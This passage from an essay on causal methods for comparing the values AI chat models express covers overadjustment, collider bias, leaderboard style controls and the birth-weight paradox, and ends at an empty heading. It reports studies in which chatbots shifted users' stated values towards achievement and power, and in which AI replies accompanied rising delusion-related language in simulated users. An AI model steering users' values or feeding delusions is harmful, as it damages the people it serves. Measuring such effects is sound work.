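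After exclusions, 1,893 people remained. Those using DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a measure of image similarity, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and the gap widened with successive attempts. They were more likely to refine an earlier prompt instead of starting afresh. Because people were randomly assigned to a system, the systems must have caused these differences in what they wrote.

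The researchers then ran each group's prompts through the other group's system. The table gives the results relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Upgrading the system without changing the prompts accounts for 51% of the improvement, and the changed prompts account for about 48%. In terms of the effects defined for swapping one AI model for another, the natural direct effect is 0.0084 and the natural indirect effect is 0.0020. Together they fall 0.0060 short of the total for the same reason as in the invented example about dreams. The newer system led users to write more detailed prompts and also produced better results from them, while the extra detail barely improved the older system's results.

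The experiment leaves little doubt that a system can change its users' messages within minutes. It is less informative about how large the change would be in conversations about personal problems, because participants had a target to match and could earn money by adapting. They changed how much detail they gave, which is not a value, although a labeller might well read it as "thoroughness" or "precision".

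*Deflecting the Value Compass* is more relevant because it measured people's values. Among its 200 US participants, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to those who read fixed text, depending on the chatbot. Most of the shift was towards self-enhancement, a group of values that includes achievement and power. Participants also wrote advice on the dilemma they had discussed, and this advice retained words and ideas from their own conversations. This matters for labelling because a labeller sees only what a person writes, not their questionnaire answers.

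However, the three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. That supports an arrow from the conversation to the user, but a comparison of models requires evidence that *different* models move users differently. If two models had identical effects on what users wrote, the values users expressed would not depend on which model they had. The experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, because with about 50 people in each condition, a gap between two chatbots would have to reach roughly 0.4 standard deviations to stand out from chance. All three chatbots also had the same instructions to act as a neutral thinking partner, which probably made them more alike than usual.

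Research on delusions suggests that the influence may be stronger over longer conversations. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used the matching methods of an observational study, but with simulated users. They gathered old Reddit posts by 1,166 people who wrote often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and by 18,596 comparable people who wrote about subjects like cooking and engineering. A language model then imitated each person, guided by five of their posts, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. A classifier scored each turn for delusion-related language. The scores rose for simulated users based on the first group and stayed level or fell for the others.

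This contrast cannot isolate the influence of the AI model, because both groups talked to the same models. The groups differed in the posts on which the simulated users were based, so the contrast compares different values of *U*, not *M*. The imitating model might also have played its assigned character more strongly over 34 turns regardless of the replies it received. In a more informative test, the researchers made the AI's replies take account of the current score, and the climb slowed substantially, so changing the replies did change what the simulated users wrote. But those users were language models too, and may follow a conversation partner more or less readily than a person would.

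The image experiment shows that different systems can lead the same kinds of people to write different text, and the experiment on values shows that conversation can shift the priorities people report. Neither measures how much two versions of Claude differ in the values they lead users to express. An analyst should include the arrow from replies to later messages but treat its strength as unknown.

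### Do users and tasks change what models write?

The case for controls depends on the arrows that run in the other direction, from the task and the user's messages to the replies. Without those arrows, it would not matter that different models attract different users.

The effect of the task is well established. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking, for example, which of two countries has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They asked the same question while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no other task. For each model and each of six such questions, they compared every pair of contexts. In 37% of the 300 comparisons, the model's choices between countries differed significantly between the two contexts. These differences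 were far larger than those from rewording the prompt.

In another part of the study, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different regions. The researchers used these choices to calculate implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region counted as much as one life in another. Changing the task shifted these rates by a median factor of 2.47. The setting was artificial because the models had to choose between two options, but the result shows that models can express different values simply because they are used for different tasks, which is a strong argument for controlling for the task.

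The models also differed in how much the task affected them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in Anthropic's 2026 comparison, gave significantly different rankings in 33 of its 60 comparisons, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15. The gap between two models may therefore be wide for one task and narrow for another. Even a perfect adjustment for task gives an average over a particular mix of tasks, so the answer would change with a different mix.

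Users' values also influence the values an assistant expresses. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, simulated ten-turn conversations between three open-weight models and a fourth model that played the user. Each scenario involved a conflict between two respectable values, such as independence and security. Without any instructions about values, the assistants leaned towards independence over security, and towards concern for everyone's welfare over personal power. When the simulated user pushed for one side, the assistant tended to follow. This pressure reversed the average leaning on welfare and power, but not on independence and security, where the original leaning was stronger.

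The researchers also steered some assistants against the user. In most of these conflicts, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning prevailed, and changes that looked successful at first often faded or reversed within a few turns. So the same push from a user can have different results depending on the model. The effects represented by the arrows from *M* and from the user's messages are therefore not additive, and a regression that gives each a single fixed coefficient could misrepresent both.

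Replies also drifted without any pressure. Between the first and tenth turns of the baseline conversations, the standardised scores of one assistant, Qwen3-14B, moved by 0.97 towards concern for everyone's welfare in one set of scenarios and by 0.87 towards security in the other. An analyst who looked only at first replies would miss such changes. However, the scores come from a statistical probe of the model's internal activations and are only a rough guide to the values a labeller would find in the text.

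A third experiment suggests that value labels may capture only part of the effect of users' messages. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a user's faulty reasoning affects a model's decisions. They looked at nine well-known biases, including the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Eight models made each decision with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that displayed one of the biases.

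Compared with no earlier message, a biased message increased bias in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no difference to GPT-4o and reduced bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku by 0.064. But a neutral message also had a significant effect on all eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neutral message raised average bias from 0.350 to 0.436, while a biased message raised it to only 0.401. The models showed no particular tendency to copy the bias they had just read.

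The biases in this experiment are errors of reasoning, not values, and the researchers inserted the messages instead of letting a user react to the model. Still, the results count against the simple view that a model mirrors what a user expresses. A labeller would record "no values" for many neutral messages, but in this experiment a neutral message often changed the reply more than the bias in a message did. Two conversations with the same value labels may therefore differ in ways that affect the replies, and adjusting for the labels would not remove those differences.

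### Which came first?

The experiments support arrows in both directions, so shared values are hard to interpret in real conversations. Huang and colleagues did not record which side voiced a value first, and they often assumed that the user influenced the model. That assumption fits some of their figures better than others. When users expressed "professionalism", the model did too in 69.1% of conversations. In many cases that probably starts with the user, for example when they ask for a professional email. The rate for "self-compassion" is almost the same, at 68.2%, but a model might introduce that phrase to someone who is being hard on themselves, and the person might then take it up. If so, the two similar rates reflect influence in opposite directions.

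The same ambiguity affects the share of conversations without user values, which was 19.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 37.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap could come from selection, if people with value-laden tasks prefer Opus (*U* → *M* and *U* → *V*). It could also come from the model's influence, if something in Opus's replies leads people to talk about what they care about (*M* → *Y*₁ → *V*₁). The labels cannot separate these explanations because the labeling prompt covers values the user "expresses or strongly implies" anywhere in the conversation.

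The gap nearly disappears within each of the two matched tasks, which favours selection as the main cause. Opus is very unlikely to have turned software requests into work on novels. But the small gaps that remain could come from either source.

Labelling the opening messages separately would be a better test. If Opus users already express more values in their first message, the model's replies in that conversation cannot have caused the difference. If the difference appears only from the second message onwards, the model's influence is the more likely explanation, although people who take longer to open up might also prefer Opus. The test only requires labelling the same transcripts again, so it is one of the easiest ways to check an arrow.

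### Short conversations

Feedback can occur only if the user writes another message after reading a reply. In a conversation with a single exchange, the user expresses values only in the opening message, so the objection to controlling for them doesn't apply. If most conversations were that short, the problem would be much smaller than the diagram suggests. The experiments with the longest exchanges are a poor guide to short conversations because they gave any influence plenty of time to build up. The simulated conversations lasted 10 and 34 turns, and the image task required at least ten attempts.

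Suppose that 70% of conversations end after one reply, and that in the other 30%, controlling for the user's values shifts the difference between two models by 0.1σ. The average difference across all conversations would then shift by about 0.03σ, which is ten times the random error in each model's average in Anthropic's study but less than a tenth of the widest gap. If only 20% of conversations ended after one reply, the shift would be 0.08σ, which is comparable to several of the differences in the study.

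Anthropic's post on the 2026 comparison does not include how long the conversations were, in turns. The useful figure would be the distribution of turns in the study's sample, separately for each model. A figure for all of Claude.ai would not be enough, because the study kept only subjective tasks, and people may discuss a difficult decision for longer than a spreadsheet formula.

It would need to be separate because the model can also affect how long a conversation lasts. Anthropic lists "suggesting next steps for the user" among the distinctive behaviours of Opus 4.7, and an offer to do more invites another message. Keeping only conversations with a single exchange therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it selects conversations partly by what the model did in them. An analyst can avoid this by keeping every conversation and examining only the first reply, but this ignores everything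 that happens later.

### Habits from earlier conversations

The model may influence even a user's opening message, because people who have used a model for months learn what it does well and what annoys them, and write accordingly. Someone used to a model that adds many warnings might begin with "no caveats, please", and a labeller might record that the user values directness.

Reputation can have the same effect on a newcomer. According to Anthropic, Claude.ai users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. A person who has read such remarks may ask for a straight answer in their first message. This is the arrow from *M* to *V*₀ that the turn-by-turn table leaves out. The image experiment ruled it out by hiding which system each participant had, but users of a real app can usually see the model's name.

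The evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. In the image study, the difference in prompt length grew throughout a session of less than half an hour, and Jahani and colleagues warn that people may become too attached to habits that suit one version of a system. But the shift in priorities in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had almost disappeared by the next task. The same paper cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, but only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Learned ways of phrasing a request may therefore outlast an incidental shift in values, though neither of the newer studies followed people long enough to show this.

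Whether these habits make *V*₀ a bad control depends on which model swap the analyst is studying. If the swap sends a single conversation to a different model, past habits are part of the user's background. Earlier use of a model affects both which model the person picks today and how they write to it, and controlling for the opening message helps to remove that confounding. If a company permanently replaces the model, users have months to learn new habits. Their later opening messages are then partly a result of the replacement, so adjusting for them would leave out part of its effect.

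## Testing whether a control removes part of the model's effect

When the model partly determines a control variable, adjusting for that variable can remove some of the difference the analyst wants to measure. Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. In *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies*, Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) define overadjustment bias as control for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a proxy caused by such a variable. They call adjustment unnecessary when it doesn't affect bias but may affect precision. Adjusting for user-expressed values can count as overadjustment bias because the labels for those values partly reflect messages that the model has influenced.

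Leaving out a variable that the treatment may have changed can also bias the estimate. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum wrote in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984) that for observational studies "no single course of action is appropriate". The analyst therefore needs some idea of how large the error could be with and without the variable.

### Drawing out warmth and then answering it

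Two equations show how much of the model's effect a control can remove. Let *V* be the warmth a user expresses and *Y* the warmth in the model's replies, both now measured on a continuous scale. A coin toss assigns each user to model A (*M* = 0) or model B (*M* = 1), and *U* is the user's unmeasured disposition.

*V* = *aM* + *bU* + noise

*Y* = *τM* + *cV* + *dU* + noise

*U* and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The coefficients are invented.

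| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.4 | Extra warmth that users express when they talk to B |
| *b* | 1 | Effect of a user's disposition on the warmth they express |
| *τ* | 0.10 | Extra warmth in B's replies to users who express the same warmth |
| *c* | 0.5 | How strongly either model's replies follow the user's warmth |
| *d* | 0 | Effect of disposition on the replies by any other route |

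A positive *c* is realistic because Huang and colleagues found that Claude often expresses values that match or complement the user's. Setting *d* to zero is a simplification that makes overadjustment the only problem.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Y* = (*τ* + *ac*)*M* + *bcU* + noise, so the total effect of switching from A to B is 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30. A regression of *Y* on both *M* and *V* gives a coefficient of only 0.10 for the model. B, the warmer model, leads users to express 0.4 more warmth, which makes its replies 0.20 warmer. Controlling for *V* removes this 0.20 from the estimated effect.

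The standard deviation of *Y* in this example is about 1.23, so the two estimates are 0.24σ and 0.08σ. These match the largest and smallest leans for which Anthropic gave figures in its 2026 comparison of three models. A control of this kind could therefore make a difference that is large by that study's standards appear small.

When models are randomly assigned, the analyst can test for this problem by rerunning the comparison with *V* as the outcome. Here the gap would be 0.4, which only the model could have caused. Adding *V* to the regression lowers the model's coefficient from 0.30 to 0.10, and in this case the drop equals *a* × *c*.

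Controlling for an inaccurate label removes less of the model's effect. If half the variation in the *V* label among each model's users were random labelling error, the adjusted estimate would be 0.20. That number is neither the total effect nor the direct effect, so it would have no simple interpretation.

### Which number to report

The smaller number, 0.10, is right if the analyst wanted the direct effect, as a developer studying the results of training usually does, but it is misleading if the report presents it as the whole difference. Someone choosing a model could conclude from "B is 0.10 warmer than A" that switching to B will make the replies 0.10 warmer, when they will become 0.30 warmer.

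Anthropic uses one set of adjusted figures for two purposes. It hopes to trace differences between models to training choices, which requires something close to a direct effect. It also concludes that people who use different Claude models "may encounter a different mix of values", which is a claim about whole conversations. The adjusted figures support this conclusion only if the models had little influence on the controls, or if the analyst adds a separate estimate of that influence.

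Anthropic wanted to exclude differences in how users asked, which is a good reason to control for whatever users brought with them. But if Sonnet 4.6's jokes led people to write more playfully, Sonnet partly caused the way they asked. A more exact description of the result would be "warmer towards users who express the same values on the same kind of task".

### Exaggerated and reversed differences

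Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that overadjustment can bias an estimate in any direction. The direction depends on whether the path that the control closes works with or against the exposure's other effects. An adjusted estimate is therefore not necessarily a cautious lower limit, although Schisterman and colleagues encouraged that reading by writing that the result would "typically" be biased towards zero.

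They illustrate this with simulated data in which education lowers the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. The total effect of education is an increase in risk of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective path and leaves an apparent increase of 13 points.

The same can happen with warmth. The table varies the two parts of model B's effect in the worked example.

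| How B behaves | Direct effect *τ* | Effect through users *ac* | Total effect | After adjusting for *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, and draws out warmth | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No warmer itself, but draws out warmth | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Warm, but users respond curtly | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Cooler, but gets users to open up | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The last row is plausible if B asks searching questions. B's replies to any given message are slightly cooler than A's, but its questions lead people to talk about their worries, and it comforts them when they do. Users would get more warmth from B, but the adjusted comparison would rank it below A. An analyst who knew the signs of *a*, *c* and *τ* could predict this, so it helps to write down the expected signs before running the regression.

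Smit and colleagues limit their rule to cases where the exposure and the mediator do not interact, and to measures such as risk differences. Odds ratios can change when an analyst adds a control, even one unrelated to the exposure. This matters for value labels because they are either present or absent, and analysts usually model such data with logistic regression, which reports odds ratios.

For example, suppose model B raises the rate of warmth from 20% to 50% among reserved users and from 50% to 80% among talkative ones. Half of each model's users are talkative, and neither model changes how much they talk. The odds ratio is 4 within each group but about 3.4 when the groups are combined, while the difference is 30 percentage points in all three cases. An analyst who saw the odds ratio rise after controlling for talkativeness might wrongly conclude that model B makes users less talkative.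 Comparing differences in percentage points avoids that mistake.

### Tasks and topics that change along the way

Task and topic labels create the same problem when a model changes what the conversation is about. For example, suppose someone describes a job offer and asks whether to take it. Model A lists the salary, the commute and the prospects, and recommends taking it. Model B asks how the person feels about leaving their present team. The person writes about guilt and a fear of failing, and B reassures them. A labeller who reads both transcripts might record A's task as "career decision" and its topic as "jobs", but B's task as "emotional support" and its topic as "anxiety".

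Adjusting for task would then compare B's conversation with A's emotional-support conversations. Most of those began with someone in distress, and A is probably warm in them too. The adjustment would therefore remove from the comparison B's habit of turning practical questions into conversations about feelings, even though that habit may be the most noticeable difference between the two models.

Controlling for the task label can remove the model's entire effect. Suppose 10% of conversations that open with a request for a verdict become emotional support with model A and 50% do with model B, and both models show warmth in 80% of emotional-support conversations and 20% of the others. A would then show warmth in 26% of all these conversations and B in 50%, but the models would not differ within any task label.

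The estimate of zero would still be useful to a developer asking whether B comforts distressed people more warmly than A, but it would mislead someone asking what happens when people bring each model a practical decision. That person would need to classify the task by the opening message, where both users asked for a verdict.

### When leaving the control out is worse

In real data, users choose their models, so *V* differs between models partly through selection and partly through the models' influence. A regression removes both parts if it adjusts for *V* and keeps both if it doesn't. Suppose B's users already have a warmer disposition than A's, by *g* on the scale of *U*. The unadjusted difference then becomes *τ* + *c*(*a* + *bg*), while the adjusted difference remains *τ*.

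| Disposition gap *g* | True total effect | Without adjustment | Adjusted for *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The two errors are equal when *g* is 0.4, where selection accounts for half the gap in user-expressed warmth. When *g* is larger, adjusting produces the smaller error. This break-even point assumes that *d* is zero, but it gives a concrete example of Rosenbaum's warning. If users sort themselves strongly among models, even a control that removes part of the effect can improve the estimate.

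Smit and colleagues similarly conclude that when a study measures a confounder only after the exposure, whether to adjust for it depends on whether adjusting or not adjusting would cause the larger bias. They urge "extreme caution". Medical researchers often cannot go back and take the earlier measurement, but an analyst with chat logs can label the opening messages.

### Removing the controls before comparing the models

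Some adjustments remove part of the model's effect because they fit the controls before comparing the models. An analyst studying hundreds of values may find it convenient to adjust the data once and then make many comparisons. The analyst first predicts each conversation's warmth from the controls, with no term for the model, and keeps the residual, which is the part the controls failed to predict. The analyst then averages the residuals for each model and compares the averages.

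This looks equivalent to a single regression on the model and the controls, but it gives a smaller answer. The first regression attributes to the controls everything that they can predict, including some warmth that is directly due to the model. For two models and a linear regression:

two-step difference = adjusted difference × (1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in *M* (the model used) that the controls predict. The two methods agree if the controls predict nothing about the model, but every average residual is zero if they predict it perfectly.

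In the worked example, with equal numbers of users on each model, *V* has a variance of 2.04. The model's influence accounts for 0.04 of that, so *R*² is 0.04/2.04, or about 2%. A regression of *Y* on *V* alone gives a slope of 0.505 instead of the correct 0.5, because it also reflects some of B's direct warmth. Users of B express 0.4 more warmth, so the first step removes 0.505 × 0.4 = 0.202 from the total difference of 0.30, leaving 0.098 instead of 0.10.

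That loss is trivial, but it grows as the controls predict the model better. With an *R*² of 30%, the estimate would fall to 0.07. A long list of tasks, topics and user values can reach a high *R*² even if each item predicts little by itself, and the model's influence on its users raises it further. Overfitting is a smaller concern in a large sample. With 200,000 conversations, 1,000 irrelevant controls would produce an *R*² of only about 0.5%.

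With three or more models, the two-step method can also create differences. In the next example, 20% of model A's conversations and 80% of B's and C's are about personal matters. The topic has no effect on warmth, A and B are equally warm, and C is 0.30 warmer than both.

| Model | Share about personal matters | Warmth in a single regression | Average residual in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | −0.07 |
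| B | 80% | 0 | −0.12 |
| C | 80% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Because C is warm and often discusses personal matters, the first regression attributes warmth to personal topics. It therefore predicts more warmth for B than for A, and B's adjusted score comes out lower than A's because B isn't actually warmer. An analyst can avoid this error by putting the models and the controls in the same regression. Removing the part that the controls predict from both the model indicators and the warmth scores gives the same result, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

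The order also matters for studies that compress many values into a few axes. Dimensionality reduction finds the directions in which conversations vary most, and first removing the variation that the controls predict can change those directions. Suppose the variance is 5 along a warmth-to-rigor direction and 3 along a depth-to-brevity direction, and the controls predict 4 of the first and 1 of the second. Warmth-to-rigor is the leading axis in the original labels. After the predicted variation is removed, the variances are 1 and 2, so depth-to-brevity leads. An analyst who keeps only the first few axes could therefore drop one along which the models really differ.

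Removing *V* can also change the standard deviation used as the unit of measurement. In the worked example, the direct effect of 0.10 is 0.08σ if σ is the standard deviation of the original scores, but 0.10σ if it is the standard deviation after removing *V*. A report that gives results in standard deviations should therefore specify which scores σ was calculated from.

Anthropic's post on its 2026 study does not make clear whether the team used either procedure. The Decoder's account suggests that the team applied the controls before deriving the axes, but does not confirm this or specify whether the regression included the models. A reader would need both facts, and the *R*² for predicting the model from the controls, to know whether the published differences are too small because the controls removed part of the model's effect.

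### Adjusting for the length and style of a reply

Analysts sometimes remove part of a model's effect on purpose. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge favoured long answers. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 64.3% against its own standard answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

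Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(model + length difference + difficulty of the instruction)

They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates. The gap between the two versions of the baseline model shrank, with the concise version at 41.9% and the detailed version at 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

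Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" and base their method on ways of estimating a controlled direct effect. They regard the judge's bias toward longer answers as an error in measuring quality, so they want to remove the part of the model's effect that passes through length. As evidence that adjusting for length helps, they report that the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. They acknowledge assuming that users of the benchmark want to compare answers of equal length. A longer answer may be better because it contains more, and the adjustment can remove that advantage too.

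In one test relevant to the two-step method, they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the bad answers' poor results to their shortness. Adding a mild penalty on the length term lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. With the penalty, the regression attributes results to the model first and to length second, whereas the two-step method attributes them to the controls first.

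Chatbot Arena began adjusting its scores for style in August 2024, using a method described in LMSYS's *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). Visitors to the site see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry regression, which estimates the strength of competitors from wins and losses, turns the votes into scores. The adjustment adds control variables to this regression for the differences between the two replies in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

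Li and colleagues call these features confounders and add that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". In a causal diagram, a confounder of this comparison would have to affect which model a visitor sees. According to Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site picks the models, usually with equal probability. A reply's length and formatting cannot affect that choice, because the model writes the reply afterwards. They are therefore mediators, as they are in AlpacaEval, and the adjusted score is closer to a direct effect, meaning the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through style, than to a score free of confounding.

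The label affects what people conclude from the score. Li and colleagues suggested that the adjusted scores better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", but also warned that length and quality may share a cause. For instance, a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step gives a longer answer that is also more likely to be right. They described their analysis as observational, and they planned to run randomised trials of the effect of style.

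Arena, then called LMArena, brought the adjustment closer to expressed values in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) by adding the number of emojis and the tone of the replies. Another model rated the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that emotionally expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the ranking and that the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. The aim was to separate quality from "stylistic embellishments", but tone can also be part of what the user wanted. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena thinks is probably because some users ask the model to make fun of them.

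Style control is still part of Arena's ranking method, according to its *FAQ*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a version for a rival leaderboard. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary regression, without style control, as the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for a bias towards the reply on the left and for an advantage for models made by the same company as the model that wrote the conversation's earlier replies. Neither correction depends on the text of the replies being compared, so neither removes credit for their content.

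The argument for removing the effect of length does not carry over easily to user-expressed values. Dubois and colleagues could argue that a judge who rewards length is making a mistake. But when a model draws out a user's worries and then comforts the user, a labeller who records the extra comfort is correctly describing the transcript. An analyst needs a different reason to remove it, such as wanting to study how the model responds to fixed text.

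Arena corrected a similar loss in its ratings of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Its Steerability score used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but this did not raise their scores. Since September 2026, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, so the score now also reflects what a model gets right the first time.

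## Testing whether a control creates a false difference

In the worked example, a user's disposition influenced the replies only through the warmth the user expressed. If disposition also influences the replies in another way, adjusting for expressed warmth can not only remove part of the model's effect but also make two equally warm models look different, or make the warmer model look colder. This can happen even when users are randomly assigned to models.

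Epidemiologists call this collider-stratification bias. User-expressed values are a collider because both the user's disposition and the model affect them. Comparing only users who express the same values therefore creates an association between the model and disposition, even if the two are unrelated among all users.

### Equal warmth from different kinds of people

Suppose we randomly assign 1,000 users to model A and 1,000 to model B, and half of each group is outgoing and half is reserved. Model B makes both kinds of user express more warmth. The models' replies depend only on whether the user is outgoing or reserved. Both models reply warmly to outgoing users 70% of the time and to reserved users 40% of the time.

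| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing users who express warmth | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Reserved users who express warmth | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Outgoing share of the users who express warmth | 80% | 64% |
| Warm replies to users who express warmth | 64% | 59% |
| Outgoing share of the other users | 20% | 17% |
| Warm replies to the other users | 46% | 45% |
| Warm replies to all users | 55% | 55% |

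Model A does little to encourage warmth, so a user who expresses warmth to it is probably outgoing. Model B gets warmth from half of the reserved users too, so warmth toward it is weaker evidence that a user is outgoing. An analyst who compares only users who express warmth is therefore comparing a mostly outgoing group for model A with a more reserved group for model B. The two models are equally warm to every kind of person, but model B looks colder in both rows, and by about 3 percentage points after averaging.

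### A wrong sign despite random assignment

The worked example used the equations *V* = *aM* + *bU* + noise for the user's warmth and *Y* = *τM* + *cV* + *dU* + noise for the model's, with *d* set to zero. Here *d* is 0.6 and the other coefficients are unchanged.

A model receives only text from the user, so *d* represents whatever the text reveals about a person that the value labels miss, which could be a lot. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a family reunion to strengthen family bonds and is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground. Their labeller would record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", because the user only alludes to the cost, but the model can still respond to that allusion.

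The true effects don't change. Random assignment gives both models users with the same average disposition, so *dU* adds equally to both sides. The total effect is still 0.30 and the direct effect 0.10. To find what a regression on *M* and *V* would estimate instead:

1. Rearrange the first equation as *V* − *aM* = *bU* + noise. An analyst who knows the model and the user's expressed warmth knows this sum, but not how much of it is disposition.
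2. *U* and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the best linear guess at *U* is *δ*(*V* − *aM*), where *δ* = *b*/(*b*² + 1) = 0.5.
3. Put this guess into the second equation, which becomes *Y* = (*τ* − *adδ*)*M* + (*c* + *dδ*)*V* + noise.

The coefficient for the model is 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.02. If two users both express a warmth of 1, the expected disposition is 0.5 for the user talking to A but 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 for the user talking to B, because B encouraged some of that user's warmth. This gap of 0.2 lowers the warmth of B's replies by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is more than B's direct advantage of 0.10.

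So the regression ranks B below A, even though B is warmer both in total and directly. Random assignment does not prevent this error, because it balances the users as they arrive, and the control then regroups them by something that happened later. In a sample as large as the one in Anthropic's 2026 study, an estimate of −0.02 would be about four standard errors below zero, so the error would look statistically significant.

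When *d* was zero, adjusting for *V* answered a different question, but it gave the correct direct effect. The new estimate doesn't answer any causal question. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) write in *Collider stratification bias II* that such estimates in general do not reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data.

The sign of the adjusted estimate depends on *d*. The estimate is 0.06 if *d* is 0.2, zero if *d* is 0.5, and −0.10 if *d* is 1. The example is also unfavourable in one respect, because it uses the maximum value of *δ*, 0.5, which occurs when *b* is 1. *δ* is smaller if disposition has little influence on what users express or determines it almost completely.

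### The birth-weight paradox

The best-known case of a control that seems to reverse an effect comes from research on smoking in pregnancy. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to die soon after birth than other babies. Yet Jacob Yerushalmy found that among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked died less often. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, smokers' babies did worse above about 3,000 grams, and later studies confirmed the pattern.

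*The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán, 2006) used causal diagrams and records of US births in 1991 to examine how maternal smoking relates to infant mortality. Infants of smokers died 1.55 times as often as infants of non-smokers. Adjusting for birth weight reduced the ratio to 1.05, and among infants under 2,500 grams it was 0.79. Overadjustment could explain the fall from 1.55 to 1.05, since smoking does some of its harm by reducing growth. It cannot easily explain the 0.79, because smoking would then have to protect small babies in some way other than through their growth.

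A collider can explain it. A baby may be small because its mother smoked, or because of malnutrition or a birth defect, which are much more dangerous. If the mother smoked, smoking is the likely reason for the low weight, but if she didn't, there must be another cause, often a worse one. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist VanderWeele, who calls this "an unfair comparison".

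| Birth-weight study | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Whether the mother smoked | Which model the user had |
| Birth weight | User-expressed values over the whole transcript |
| A birth defect or malnutrition | The user's unmeasured disposition |
| The infant's death | Warmth in the model's replies |

In both cases, the two causes also act in the same direction. Smoking and birth defects both lower birth weight, and model B and a warm disposition both raise expressed warmth. Adjusting makes the exposure's effect look weaker than it is in each case.

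The analogy is weaker on the size of the effects. A serious birth defect can greatly reduce a baby's weight and chance of survival, while an ordinary difference in temperament probably has a modest effect on a chatbot's replies. The timing also differs, since a baby has one birth weight, fixed before the outcome, but a user's values accumulate between replies.

With conversations, the analyst can also reduce the distortion by labeling more of the text, which often isn't possible with birth records. If the analyst added a label for warmth in the opening message, and half of the label's variation reflected disposition while the rest was unrelated error, the estimate in the worked example would rise from −0.02 to 0.02. The sign would then be correct, but the estimate would still be well below 0.10.

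Researchers still dispute what causes the paradox. A rival approach divides the deaths at each week of pregnancy by the number of fetuses still at risk, instead of by the number of babies born that week. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* notes that the mortality curves no longer cross under this approach, and attributes the crossing to differences in how birth rates rise as pregnancy advances. The birth-weight data are therefore consistent with the collider explanation but don't prove it.

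### An experiment in which the true effect was known

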